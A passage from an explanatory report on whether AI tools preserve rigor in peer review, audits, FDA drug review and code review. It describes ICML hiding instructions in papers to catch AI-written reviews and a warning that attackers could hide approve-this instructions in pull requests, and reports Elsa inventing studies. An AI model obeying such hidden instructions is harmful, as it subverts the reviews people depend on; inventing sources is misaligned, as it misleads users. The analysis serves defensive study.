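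The size of the problem is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in the archive Topaz's team audited were invented in August 2025, more than 20 times the share implied by the *Lancet* figures. One likely reason is that Topaz's team started from references with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, which invented references may often lack. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, count any rise in unmatched references as invention.

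Reviewers at well-staffed conferences miss invented citations too. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper. But nobody knows how many papers with invented citations the reviewers rejected, so these figures don't give a catch rate either.

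Most affected papers have only one or two invented citations, and the research may otherwise be fine. Sakai and colleagues also warn against assuming that the author used AI, since people can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Either way, the author never opened the cited source.

### Are reviewers missing more of the other errors?

Published machine-learning papers contain more mistakes than they used to. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text, in 2,500 papers. The average number found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. People checked 316 of the reported mistakes and found that 263 were real, most of them minor.

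These errors got past reviewers, so they are close to what one would want to measure. The increase also appears in the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers, so longer appendices don't fully explain it. But reviewers may be catching the same share of errors as before, while authors make more mistakes or write papers with more mathematics, where there is more to get wrong. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers, but only to test their software, which found 60% of them. Giving papers like these to human reviewers under different workloads would be a much better test of rigor.

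Reviewers often disagreed even before ChatGPT. In 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again. This fraction is larger than 23% because it counts only accepted papers. For example, if each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23, about half of each committee's choices are papers that the other one rejected.

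*The Review Lottery* (2026) reports a figure of 25.9% from a similar experiment in 2014. So review didn't become noticeably more arbitrary over seven years of rapid growth, which counts against the idea that volume alone ruins review.

More agreement among reviewers isn't always a good sign, though. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how much the criticisms in different reviews of the same ICLR paper overlap. The score rose from 12.2 for the 2026 conference to 22.0 for 2027. It may have risen because reviewers are asking similar AI models what is wrong with a paper, which would make their reviews less independent. That may not be the whole explanation, because reviews of the same paper were already growing more alike before ChatGPT.

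Review length is a weak guide to how peer review has changed. *Execution and Evaluation* reports that the average ICLR review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, then fell to 425 in 2024 and was 439 in 2026. Emi found that AI-written reviews were longer than others, so the other 2026 reviews must have averaged fewer than 439 words.

Attempts to score the quality of reviews have produced conflicting results. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), an AI judge rated the analysis in ICLR reviews at 3.03 out of 5 in both 2021 and 2022, 2.91 in 2023 and 2.80 in 2025. Something other than ChatGPT must explain the first part of the drop, because ICLR collects its reviews in the autumn before the conference, and reviewers had written most of the 2023 ones before ChatGPT came out. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) used a different quality score and found almost no change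 from year to year at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, even among the lowest-scoring tenth of reviews.

Retractions are even weaker evidence about recent reviewing. Semafor reports that one publisher retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023, but retractions often come years after a paper passes review, and their number depends on how hard people look for fraud.

### What journals and conferences have tried

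Requiring authors to review is the most direct way to make reviewing capacity keep up with submissions. After 2024, ICLR began requiring every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. A paper needs about four reviews and each reviewer writes about four, so one reviewer per submission is roughly enough. But the rule doesn't give reviewers expertise or more time, and people who review only because they have to are presumably more tempted to let AI do it.

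The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a similar requirement, and in 2026 it set out to catch reviewers who broke its AI rules. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers hid an instruction in every paper telling AI models to include two particular phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by accident.

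The trap caught 506 reviewers who had promised not to use AI and had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted. The evidence that they broke the rule is strong, but others may have broken it undetected, because the trick was public for most of the review period and mainly catches people who paste a paper into a chatbot and copy out the answer. The results also don't show that the remaining reviews got better. In the short run, the penalty adds to the workload, because area chairs may have to find replacements for the deleted reviews.

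ICLR relied more on human judgment. It ran two AI detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as fully AI-generated. The area chairs then decided whether a review was poor, and ICLR says it will drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor ones. This policy avoids punishing someone who used AI to write up a sound opinion, but it gives area chairs more work.

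To find invented citations, ICLR searched databases and the web for every reference in every submission. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. ICLR then desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented citation. These papers were among the 779 it desk-rejected that year for violations of all kinds. The check works because it looks for the error directly rather than relying on busy reviewers to notice it. It can't detect when a cited paper is real but doesn't support the claim, which is probably a more common problem.

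Preprint sites screen papers much more lightly. On arXiv, the main one for physics, mathematics and computer science, Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in rejected papers as in accepted ones. But about 79% of all invented references were in papers that moderators accepted, since moderators don't set out to check reference lists. The Decoder reports that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors.

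In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Such papers are easy to produce with AI because they need no new experiments. The rule saves moderators' time but shifts the checking to journals and conferences that are also short of time.

Some conferences cap the number of papers each author can submit. A cap would stop someone from submitting 40 papers, but it may not do much to reduce invented citations. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors responsible for these citations tend to work in small teams and had published far less than their peers before AI tools arrived. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest submission fees that rise with each simultaneous submission, with allowances for people with little money. They offer this as an idea to discuss, and there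 is no evidence yet on whether it would work.

### The case for AI-assisted papers

Researchers with good results but poor English have always been at a disadvantage. Sakai and colleagues worry about invented citations, but they also say AI improves translation and grammar and gives non-native speakers a fairer chance to take part.

The *Organization Science* data offer limited support for this. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams', after adjusting for AI use and readability. Using more AI didn't narrow that gap. Among papers that went out for review, heavier AI use was associated with more rejections for other teams but not for these. AI might be helping them enough at that stage to offset the weaknesses of AI-heavy papers. The Flesch formula would miss much of the benefit because it ignores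 grammar. A count of accepted papers would also miss much of it if AI mainly saves a good researcher three weeks of writing.

Peer review also missed serious errors before AI tools were widely used, so it would be a mistake to compare today's reviewing with a version that caught everything. Bianchi and colleagues describe an ICLR 2020 paper in which one error in probability theory invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. Reviewers had accepted it almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

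## When AI saves time in audits and government safety approvals, where does the time go?

It isn't clear yet where the saved time goes. One large audit client has used AI to argue for a lower fee, and the FDA has promised faster reviews, but neither case shows whether the checking got better or worse. The evidence on what auditors do when they run short of time is much better. Many admit to signing off on work they haven't finished, and rushed audits tend to be worse.

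### What an audit checks, and who pays for it

Each year, companies publish accounts of what they earned, own and owe. An outside audit firm checks whether those accounts contain serious errors or signs of fraud. Auditors can't examine every transaction at a large company, so they work out where mistakes are most likely and test samples. They might count the stock in a warehouse or compare recorded sales with delivery notes. They also ask managers to explain anything unusual. Someone signs off each step, and the firm then gives its opinion on the accounts as a whole.

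Firms budget this work in hours. Suppose a firm charges a fixed $100,000 for an audit, expects it to take 1,000 hours, and pays staff $80 an hour. The firm makes $20,000 if the audit takes 1,000 hours and nothing if it takes 1,250, so managers have a strong reason to keep staff within the budget.

Suppose AI saves 200 of those hours, worth $16,000, and the tools cost nothing extra. The firm can spend the hours on deeper testing, cut the fee, have its staff audit another client, or keep the money. Only deeper testing makes the audit more rigorous, but the other options don't weaken it as long as the AI does the work as well as people did.

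The client has little reason to insist on deeper testing, because it pays the fee and many of the people who rely on the audit, such as investors and lenders, can't see how thorough it was. Auditors have reasons to resist pressure for a cheap audit, since missing a fraud can lead to lawsuits and fines. But they depend on the companies they check, much as outside evaluators of AI models depend on the labs for access.

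### The shortcuts auditors admit to

An auditor who is short of time can sign off a step without finishing it, which researchers call premature sign-off. Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which about 58% of auditors had done this at some point in their careers, and a 1997 study in which 78% admitted to it in the previous year. They suggest the problem may have been getting worse. The increase is large for six years, so differences between the samples or the questions probably explain some of it.

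These percentages also count people rather than audit steps, so someone who once skipped a trivial check counts the same as someone who skips important ones every week. The figures show that many auditors skipped checks, but not how much of a typical audit they left undone.

Willett and Page (1996), in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, looked for similar shortcuts in Britain in a postal survey of people who had just passed their final accountancy exams. Shortcuts were fairly common and were linked to time budget pressure, a belief that the firm accepted shortcuts, and work that felt unimportant.

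Auditors can also accept a weak explanation from the client. Suppose sales jump in the last week of December, and a manager says a big order came in. The auditor could ask for the order and the delivery note, or just write down the answer and move on. Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007), in *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type*, studied the acceptance of weak explanations and premature sign-off among auditors in New Zealand. They found a strong link between premature sign-off and time budget pressure, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*.

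The same paper cites a 1986 study in which auditors were more likely to skip steps they considered unimportant. In a 2004 study, time pressure led auditors to accept more doubtful evidence, but they tended to cut sample sizes when the risk of a misstatement was low. Smaller samples are sensible in that case if auditors judge the risk correctly, but they have to judge it before doing the work.

A 2006 study, also cited there, found that premature sign-off became more common as budgets got tighter, but less common again when they were extremely tight. Perhaps people stop trying to meet a budget that seems impossible.

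*The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* also presents a survey of 145 UK auditors at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Respondents thought they shouldn't under-report their hours but knowingly did so when budgets were tight. They recorded client work as non-chargeable time or did it in their own time. The client still gets the full audit in these cases, but the firm's records make the budget look realistic. If an audit takes 1,100 hours and staff record 1,000, managers have no obvious reason to allow more next year.

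Unreported hours could also make it hard to tell how much time AI saves. Suppose managers cut the budget from 1,000 hours to 800 because of a new tool, but the work still takes 1,000. If staff don't report the extra 200 hours, the records will wrongly show that the tool saved 200 hours.

### Busy seasons and shorter deadlines

Researchers often test whether time pressure makes accounts less reliable by comparing busy periods with quiet ones. Many companies end their financial year in December, so their audits pile up in the same few months. *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (López and Peters, 2012) analyzed 8,384 yearly observations of companies from 2006 to 2009 and found that those with December year-ends had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain earnings benchmarks.

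Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet shown up as cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. They are abnormal when they differ from what a statistical model predicts for that company. This can mean that managers manipulated the numbers and the auditor let them, or that the company had an unusual year.

Companies that end their fiscal year in December may differ from others in ways unrelated to their auditors. But López and Peters also found that the pattern was stronger when more of an auditor's clients had the same year-end. Differences between the companies would not explain that as easily.

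In *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, Heo, Kwon and Tan used unusually detailed Korean data on the hours worked by auditors of each rank. They generally found that audit quality was lower in the busy season and that firms gave senior auditors a smaller role in those audits. Rigor could therefore fall even if total hours don't, because an hour from a trainee may not replace an hour from someone with ten years' experience.

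A better test came when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the U.S. financial markets regulator, twice shortened the deadline for some companies' annual reports. In *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that earnings quality fell, but only where auditors actually had fewer days between the end of the year and their report. If something else had caused the decline, earnings quality would probably have fallen at companies whose auditors lost no time, too.

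*Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* found that companies with the shorter deadlines also became more likely to introduce new misstatements. Misstatements are a closer measure than accruals of the errors that audits miss. But the companies' own accountants also had less time, so the auditors may have received worse accounts. New rules on internal controls added to auditors' work in the same period, so the effect of the deadlines is harder to isolate.

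According to *Unexpected Consequences*, the new rules strained auditors' resources, and the way auditors divided those resources harmed clients whose deadlines had not changed. A company that looks only at the team with a new deadline could miss similar harm.

Relieving workload pressure didn't improve audit quality in every case. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* studied companies that moved their year-end to or from an auditor's busy period. When they moved to a quieter time, fees and audit effort fell, and audit quality stayed about the same. This is evidence against the idea that busy seasons do a lot of harm. It is also a useful precedent for AI, because the reduced pressure led to cheaper audits and less work for auditors, with no sign of deeper testing.

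South Korea took the opposite approach by setting standard hours for audits. Hours and fees went up, and quality tended to improve, according to a Korean Accounting Association study covered in Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*. Companies, which had reason to be critical because they were paying the higher fees, objected that the improvement in quality was only a tendency, without a clear correlation.

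### Who gets the hours that AI saves in an audit?

At least one client, KPMG International, which coordinates one of the Big Four, has demanded a share of the savings from AI. It threatened to replace its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, unless the firm cut its fee significantly. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that the fee then fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025.

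The discount wasn't all due to AI. KPMG also argued that its books weren't especially complicated and that Grant Thornton knew the business well enough to work faster. The lower fee doesn't show that Grant Thornton did less checking. In the earlier example, a firm that saves 200 hours can cut its $100,000 fee by 14% and still have $2,000 left for extra testing. If AI saves only 100 hours, the firm is $6,000 short and must accept a lower profit or cut another 75 hours.

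*The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* cites a 1999 study in which senior auditors under fee pressure adjusted their audit plans less for riskier clients. So a client who overestimates what AI can do might push for a lower fee and get an audit that does too little where the risk is highest.

But KPMG's discount wasn't typical. The Irish Times cites a November 2025 survey by the data provider Ideagen Audit Analytics, in which average audit fees had risen in all but one of the European countries covered. Clients as a group don't seem to have received the savings by then, although fees might have risen faster without AI. Audit firms also have to pay for the tools, and Grant Thornton said its fees reflect the cost of both its people and its technology.

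AI could well make audits more rigorous, because some tools scan every transaction for unusual patterns, where people could check only a sample. But someone still has to look into what the tool finds. If it scans 200,000 entries and flags 0.5% of them, auditors have 1,000 entries to examine. At six minutes each, that takes 100 hours, so a firm that has already committed the saved hours elsewhere may not have enough time to follow up.

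The *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest UK audit firms manage such tools. It found that all six firms checked that tools worked as intended and gave reliable results before using them widely. Only two listed a tool's limitations on their approval forms, though others covered them in training or guidance.

None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing, and one firm reported usage against targets. These figures can't show whether a tool helps. A tool might work as designed and still make an audit worse, for instance if auditors stop asking questions whenever it flags nothing.

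The FRC gathered its evidence in 2024, when the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other general help. The firms told the regulator that they wanted to get better at measuring the effects on quality, so they may measure more now. The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and on agents in audits. PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* reports that the regulator stressed the guidance was not a response to quality problems it had found.

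Official inspections also give no sign that audits at the six largest firms got worse. The law firm Linklaters (2025) reports that five of the six achieved positive results in at least 90% of cases in the FRC's 2025 review, a substantial improvement on the year before. The FRC cited investments in culture, leadership and controls. These results make a collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't show what AI contributed, and neither they nor the fee figures show whether the saved hours went into deeper testing, more clients or profit.

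### Faster reviews at the FDA

AI could save the FDA a lot of time by helping reviewers find and organize large amounts of information. Officials said at a 2026 conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering what they needed from guidance documents, regulatory history and companies' submissions, according to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration launched its AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. Its intended uses include summarizing reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing clinical trial plans and choosing facilities to inspect (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). Elsa doesn't decide whether to approve a drug.

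The FDA promised that AI would make reviews much faster. Before launching Elsa, its AI tool, the FDA (2025) quoted an official who could now do review tasks "in minutes that used to take three days." Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* describes a more ambitious goal of having AI make the initial assessment of an application. But Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, gave conflicting accounts of Elsa's importance. According to NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, he had said it would revolutionize approvals, then told CNN that most staff used it to organize work, such as finding studies and summarizing meetings.

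Faster work can make patients safer as well as get drugs to them sooner. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's AI chief, said the agency had needed at least three to four weeks to produce studies from Sentinel, its system for tracking product safety. He thought AI might produce them in real time, RAPS reports. If he is right, the agency could learn of a dangerous side effect weeks earlier.

Whether faster reviews are less careful depends on how much faster managers expect them to be. Suppose a review takes 100 hours, half for gathering information and half for judging it. If AI cuts the gathering to 10 hours, the whole review takes 60. The reviewer could spend the 40 hours saved studying the evidence, or could handle about two-thirds more applications without losing any time for judgment. But if managers expect the reviewer to handle twice as many, each application gets 50 hours, which leaves 40 for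 judgment. If checking the AI's work takes another 20 hours, only 20 remain for judgment.

### Do reviewers have time to check Elsa's work?

When the FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, it said that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of the outputs. Some of its staff had earlier described how much work this can involve. CNN spoke to six current and former employees in July 2025, according to Gizmodo. Three had found Elsa helpful for things like meeting notes and summaries, but three said it invented studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one of the employees as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Another complained of wasting a lot of extra time because they had to be so vigilant when using Elsa, according to Futurism.

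Six people can't represent a whole agency, and Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, spoke to other staff who found the tool accurate and helpful. Makary told CNN that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary.

The complaints are also more than a year old and concern an early version. Athni notes that the FDA has since switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. The current version may invent far fewer studies, which would save checking time but could also make people less alert to the remaining mistakes. In the BioSpace article *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School said that people tend to trust AI systems and that having a person review everything works less well than it sounds.

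AI can also make mistakes without making up facts. Turow writes that Steven Musser, a senior FDA official, warned at the 2026 conference that AI doesn't judge the quality of scientific evidence. It might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without considering whether the three were better studies. A reviewer could confirm that all 103 papers exist and still reach the wrong conclusion.

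Athni worries that reviewers who rely on such summaries will read less of the original evidence and gradually get worse at spotting errors. This is plausible, since some reviewers may notice that two documents conflict while gathering them. If so, some of the "gathering" in the 100-hour example was part of the checking.

Staff cuts could also use up the saved time. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. The agency already had trouble recruiting and keeping staff, which had led to deficiencies in some of its oversight, according to *FDA* (2026) by GAO, the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). If AI does the work of people who left, the remaining reviewers may have no more time for each application than before.

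Fierce Biotech reports that the FDA missed several decision dates in the first months of 2025. AI could help the agency meet such dates without rushing, but the agency could also respond to the time saved by promising earlier dates. That would be a concern if the disputed study is right that drugs approved near deadlines do more harm.

### Promises without outcome data

The announcements of the FDA's first AI pilot and of Elsa 4.0 include no data on total review times or errors. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the agency gave little detail about the pilot. An official's claim to have saved three days on one task may be accurate, but it doesn't show how long a whole review takes or whether it catches as many problems as before.

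Turow reports that officials gave one accuracy figure at the 2026 conference, which was 98% for AI-assisted removal of confidential information from documents. If that means 98% of individual decisions were correct, 10,000 decisions would include 200 mistakes. The figure also isn't much help in estimating errors in safety reviews, because removing trade secrets is very different from judging whether a drug damages the liver. The agency has an automated system for testing AI output against its own data, which could in principle provide better evidence.

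Leadership changes make it harder to predict what the FDA will do with the time. Makary and Walsh have both left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. But by November the agency had quietly shelved Makary's controversial program for very fast reviews, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

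The agency has also begun using AI to decide where it can check less. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* describes a pilot of one-day inspections for facilities that an AI-backed analysis rates as low-risk. Inspectors could spend the saved days at riskier facilities and might catch more problems overall. But if the analysis wrongly rates a facility as low-risk, a one-day visit is less likely than a full inspection to reveal the mistake. Full inspections of a random sample of these facilities would show how often the analysis makes this mistake.

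## Can automated reviewers replace the lost human attention?

Automated reviewers can replace some of the lost human attention, and they already find many bugs that people miss. How much they can replace depends on the kind of check they do. Proof checkers and ordinary software tests apply fixed rules, so their checks stay just as strict when the queue grows. AI reviewers read an item and comment on it, and like a human colleague, they can misunderstand it. Sorting systems decide which items a person needs to review.

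### Proofs that a computer can check

Automated checking keeps up with AI output best in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved a series of well-known open problems, and proof checkers verified many of the main results. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from earlier ones, however confident its tone. Nobody has to read a 50,000-line proof to know that its steps are valid.

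But the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. People must still check that the statement means what its authors say it means. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a bridge never carries more than its limit, and writes this as "the limit minus the load is never below zero." If both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement is then true of every bridge, even an overloaded one, and the checker would correctly accept a proof of it.

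People also need to read the definitions the statement uses and any extra assumptions, because contradictory assumptions make anything provable. That might mean carefully reading two pages instead of 50,000 lines, and a longer proof doesn't add to the reading.

Few software projects specify this precisely what the program should do. Most rely on tests, each of which covers only particular cases. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that people had already checked. The audit found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of those tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because the audit covered tasks that a leading model had trouble solving.

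AI can write more tests, but they may not catch more bugs. Bhati describes a Meta tool that generated tests and then filtered them. Only 57% of the generated tests passed reliably, and only 25% covered code that the existing tests had missed. If an agent misunderstands what a feature should do, its code and tests may contain the same mistake, so the tests will pass anyway.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

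Researchers usually test automated reviewers on bugs that people have already found and fixed. They trace each bug back to the PR that introduced it, then have an AI review that PR without telling it about the bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 174 bugs from 11 open-source Python projects, and the best systems found about a third. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of them within its first five comments.

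Newer models seem to explain most of this gap. Pereira and colleagues tested older models, and only on bugs that had escaped review. In the larger test, human reviewers had caught half the bugs before merging, and these were easier for the AI to find too. GPT-5 mini, a small model used in both tests, found 33.7% of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in the larger one, so the escaped bugs in the two tests seem about equally hard to find.

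Opus 5 found 64.2% of the escaped bugs. That is below the 82% needed to offset a doubled load in the second section's model, but close to the 66% needed for a team whose reviews already miss a lot. Models released since the test ended in July may do better.

AI reviewers did worse on company code than on open-source code. Yang and colleagues also tested four models on 800 bugs from two very large private repositories, and performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to look at other files, run the code or know the product. The lower visibility explains about a fifth of the drop. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the open-source code in training.

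In the test by Pereira and colleagues, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial automated reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

The number of comments matters too, because someone has to read them. These figures, averaged from the results of Yang and colleagues, show that part of the recent improvement came from models writing more:

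| | Bugs found by the first comment | Bugs found within five comments | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |

If a reviewer has 15 minutes for a PR and spends one minute on each of six comments, nine minutes are left for the code. The study didn't measure how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

### Better reviews, but no less trouble keeping up

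In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers who answered the question said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made their reviews worse. Most (68%) also said AI had made their reviews faster. Yet those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Overall, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier.

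These answers are compatible if AI shortens each review but more PRs arrive. If a review takes 20 minutes instead of 24 and the number of PRs rises by half, total review time still rises by 25%.

Checking the AI's comments also takes time. Of the respondents who described how they handled such comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. Many had good reason to, since 35% said the comments were inaccurate at least half the time. AI also missed important issues at least half the time, according to 54%. One interviewee had seen people follow a plausible-sounding comment that made no sense and introduce new problems into the code.

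People may also misjudge whether AI has improved their reviews. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who had an AI-written review found a larger number of minor issues, but not of serious ones. The AI reviews changed where the developers looked and didn't save them time.

### A randomized trial at ICLR

The best-designed test of AI help for reviewers comes from scientific peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the ICLR 2025 conference, where researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the AI could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point to a part of the paper that answered the reviewer's question, or ask for a more professional tone. The reviewer could ignore all of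 these suggestions.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure leaves out reviews that were chosen for feedback but didn't get any, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. Even if none of those reviews were updated, the rate for everyone chosen would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. But these cases came from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions, so they don't represent everyone who received feedback. The feedback made the average review only 14 words longer than it would otherwise have been. It had no statistically significant effect on whether papers were accepted.

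The system was meant to improve reviewers' existing criticisms, not suggest new ones, so it wouldn't alert a reviewer who had missed a broken proof. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers about the tool in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*. According to *AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, respondents generally said that the tool improved their reviews but wasn't especially helpful, because it was mostly "polishing prose."

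The trial is good evidence that AI can make reviews clearer for about 50 cents each. It doesn't show that reviewers caught more errors, and the model it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old. A current model might find the broken proof itself.

### When people stop looking

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough, matters a great deal for estimates of what people and AI can catch together. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 would jointly catch 82.1% of the bugs in the open-source test. The calculation adds 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed to the half they had caught, so it assumes that people with an AI reviewer would still find everything they had found without one.

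If people stopped looking altogether, the AI would catch 71.9% of bugs, so about 28 of every 100 would escape instead of 18. That is a considerable loss, but people alone had missed 50, so a team could rely too heavily on the AI and still let fewer bugs through than before. The loss would be larger on company code, where the AI did worse.

People seem to review AI agents' PRs less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed PRs from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written PRs in the same repositories fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

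The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload. Reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that the agents could be trusted with certain jobs. PRs didn't get larger, but the code may still have improved. The change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so improvements in the agents are a less likely explanation. The results don't show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes, and they concern trust in AI authors, which may differ from trust in AI reviewers.

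There is little direct evidence about trust in AI reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws its advice about time pressure from a pathology experiment on automation bias, and warns that pathology isn't software review. Newman and colleagues found that 46% of developers worried at least half the time that, after relying on AI, they hadn't reviewed enough themselves. Developers had helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but not for this one. Some people instead ignore AI comments because earlier versions of the tool were so noisy.

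One unchecked mistake can also affect later steps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent links a small change to the wrong problem report, and the change's author approves the link without reading it. Another agent then uses that report to summarize the change, and a third assigns reviewers who know the wrong part of the product.

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 74% of respondents to a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, said a person always or usually verifies what AI review tools flag. This catches false alarms, but someone also has to read the code the tools didn't flag to catch what they missed.

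### Would an AI reviewer notice an AI author's mistake?

The catch rates above may not apply to AI-written code. The bugs in the larger test come from changes made between 2015 and 2026, so people must have written many of them. An AI reviewer could be good at finding human mistakes and still overlook the ones it would make itself.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. The survey had only 377 respondents, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies decide they need a separate reviewer. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that nobody else reads it.

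Nobody seems to have measured directly how often an AI reviewer shares an AI author's blind spots. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus wants to replace most human review with AI, but he treats the extent of shared blind spots as an open question and proposes experiments that vary both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it.

Yang and colleagues found that using several AI agents improved bug detection by only 4.7%, at more than five times the cost. The agents seem to have mostly missed the same bugs, since the gain would probably have been much larger if their misses had been unrelated. This evidence is indirect, and another agent may have dropped some good findings when it combined their comments. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues still rated multiple agents or repeated passes as one of the most helpful ways to improve AI review.

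AI reviewers also sometimes accepted misleading PR descriptions and code comments as accurate. This could be a particular problem when an AI wrote the change, because it may describe faulty code clearly and confidently. Using a reviewer model from a different company than the author model wouldn't necessarily help, because it would read the same misleading text.

An attacker could exploit this trust. Monperrus warns that someone could hide an instruction in a pull request telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and that no complete defense exists. ICML used the same trick to catch reviewers who pasted papers into a chatbot.

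### How Meta decides which changes need a person

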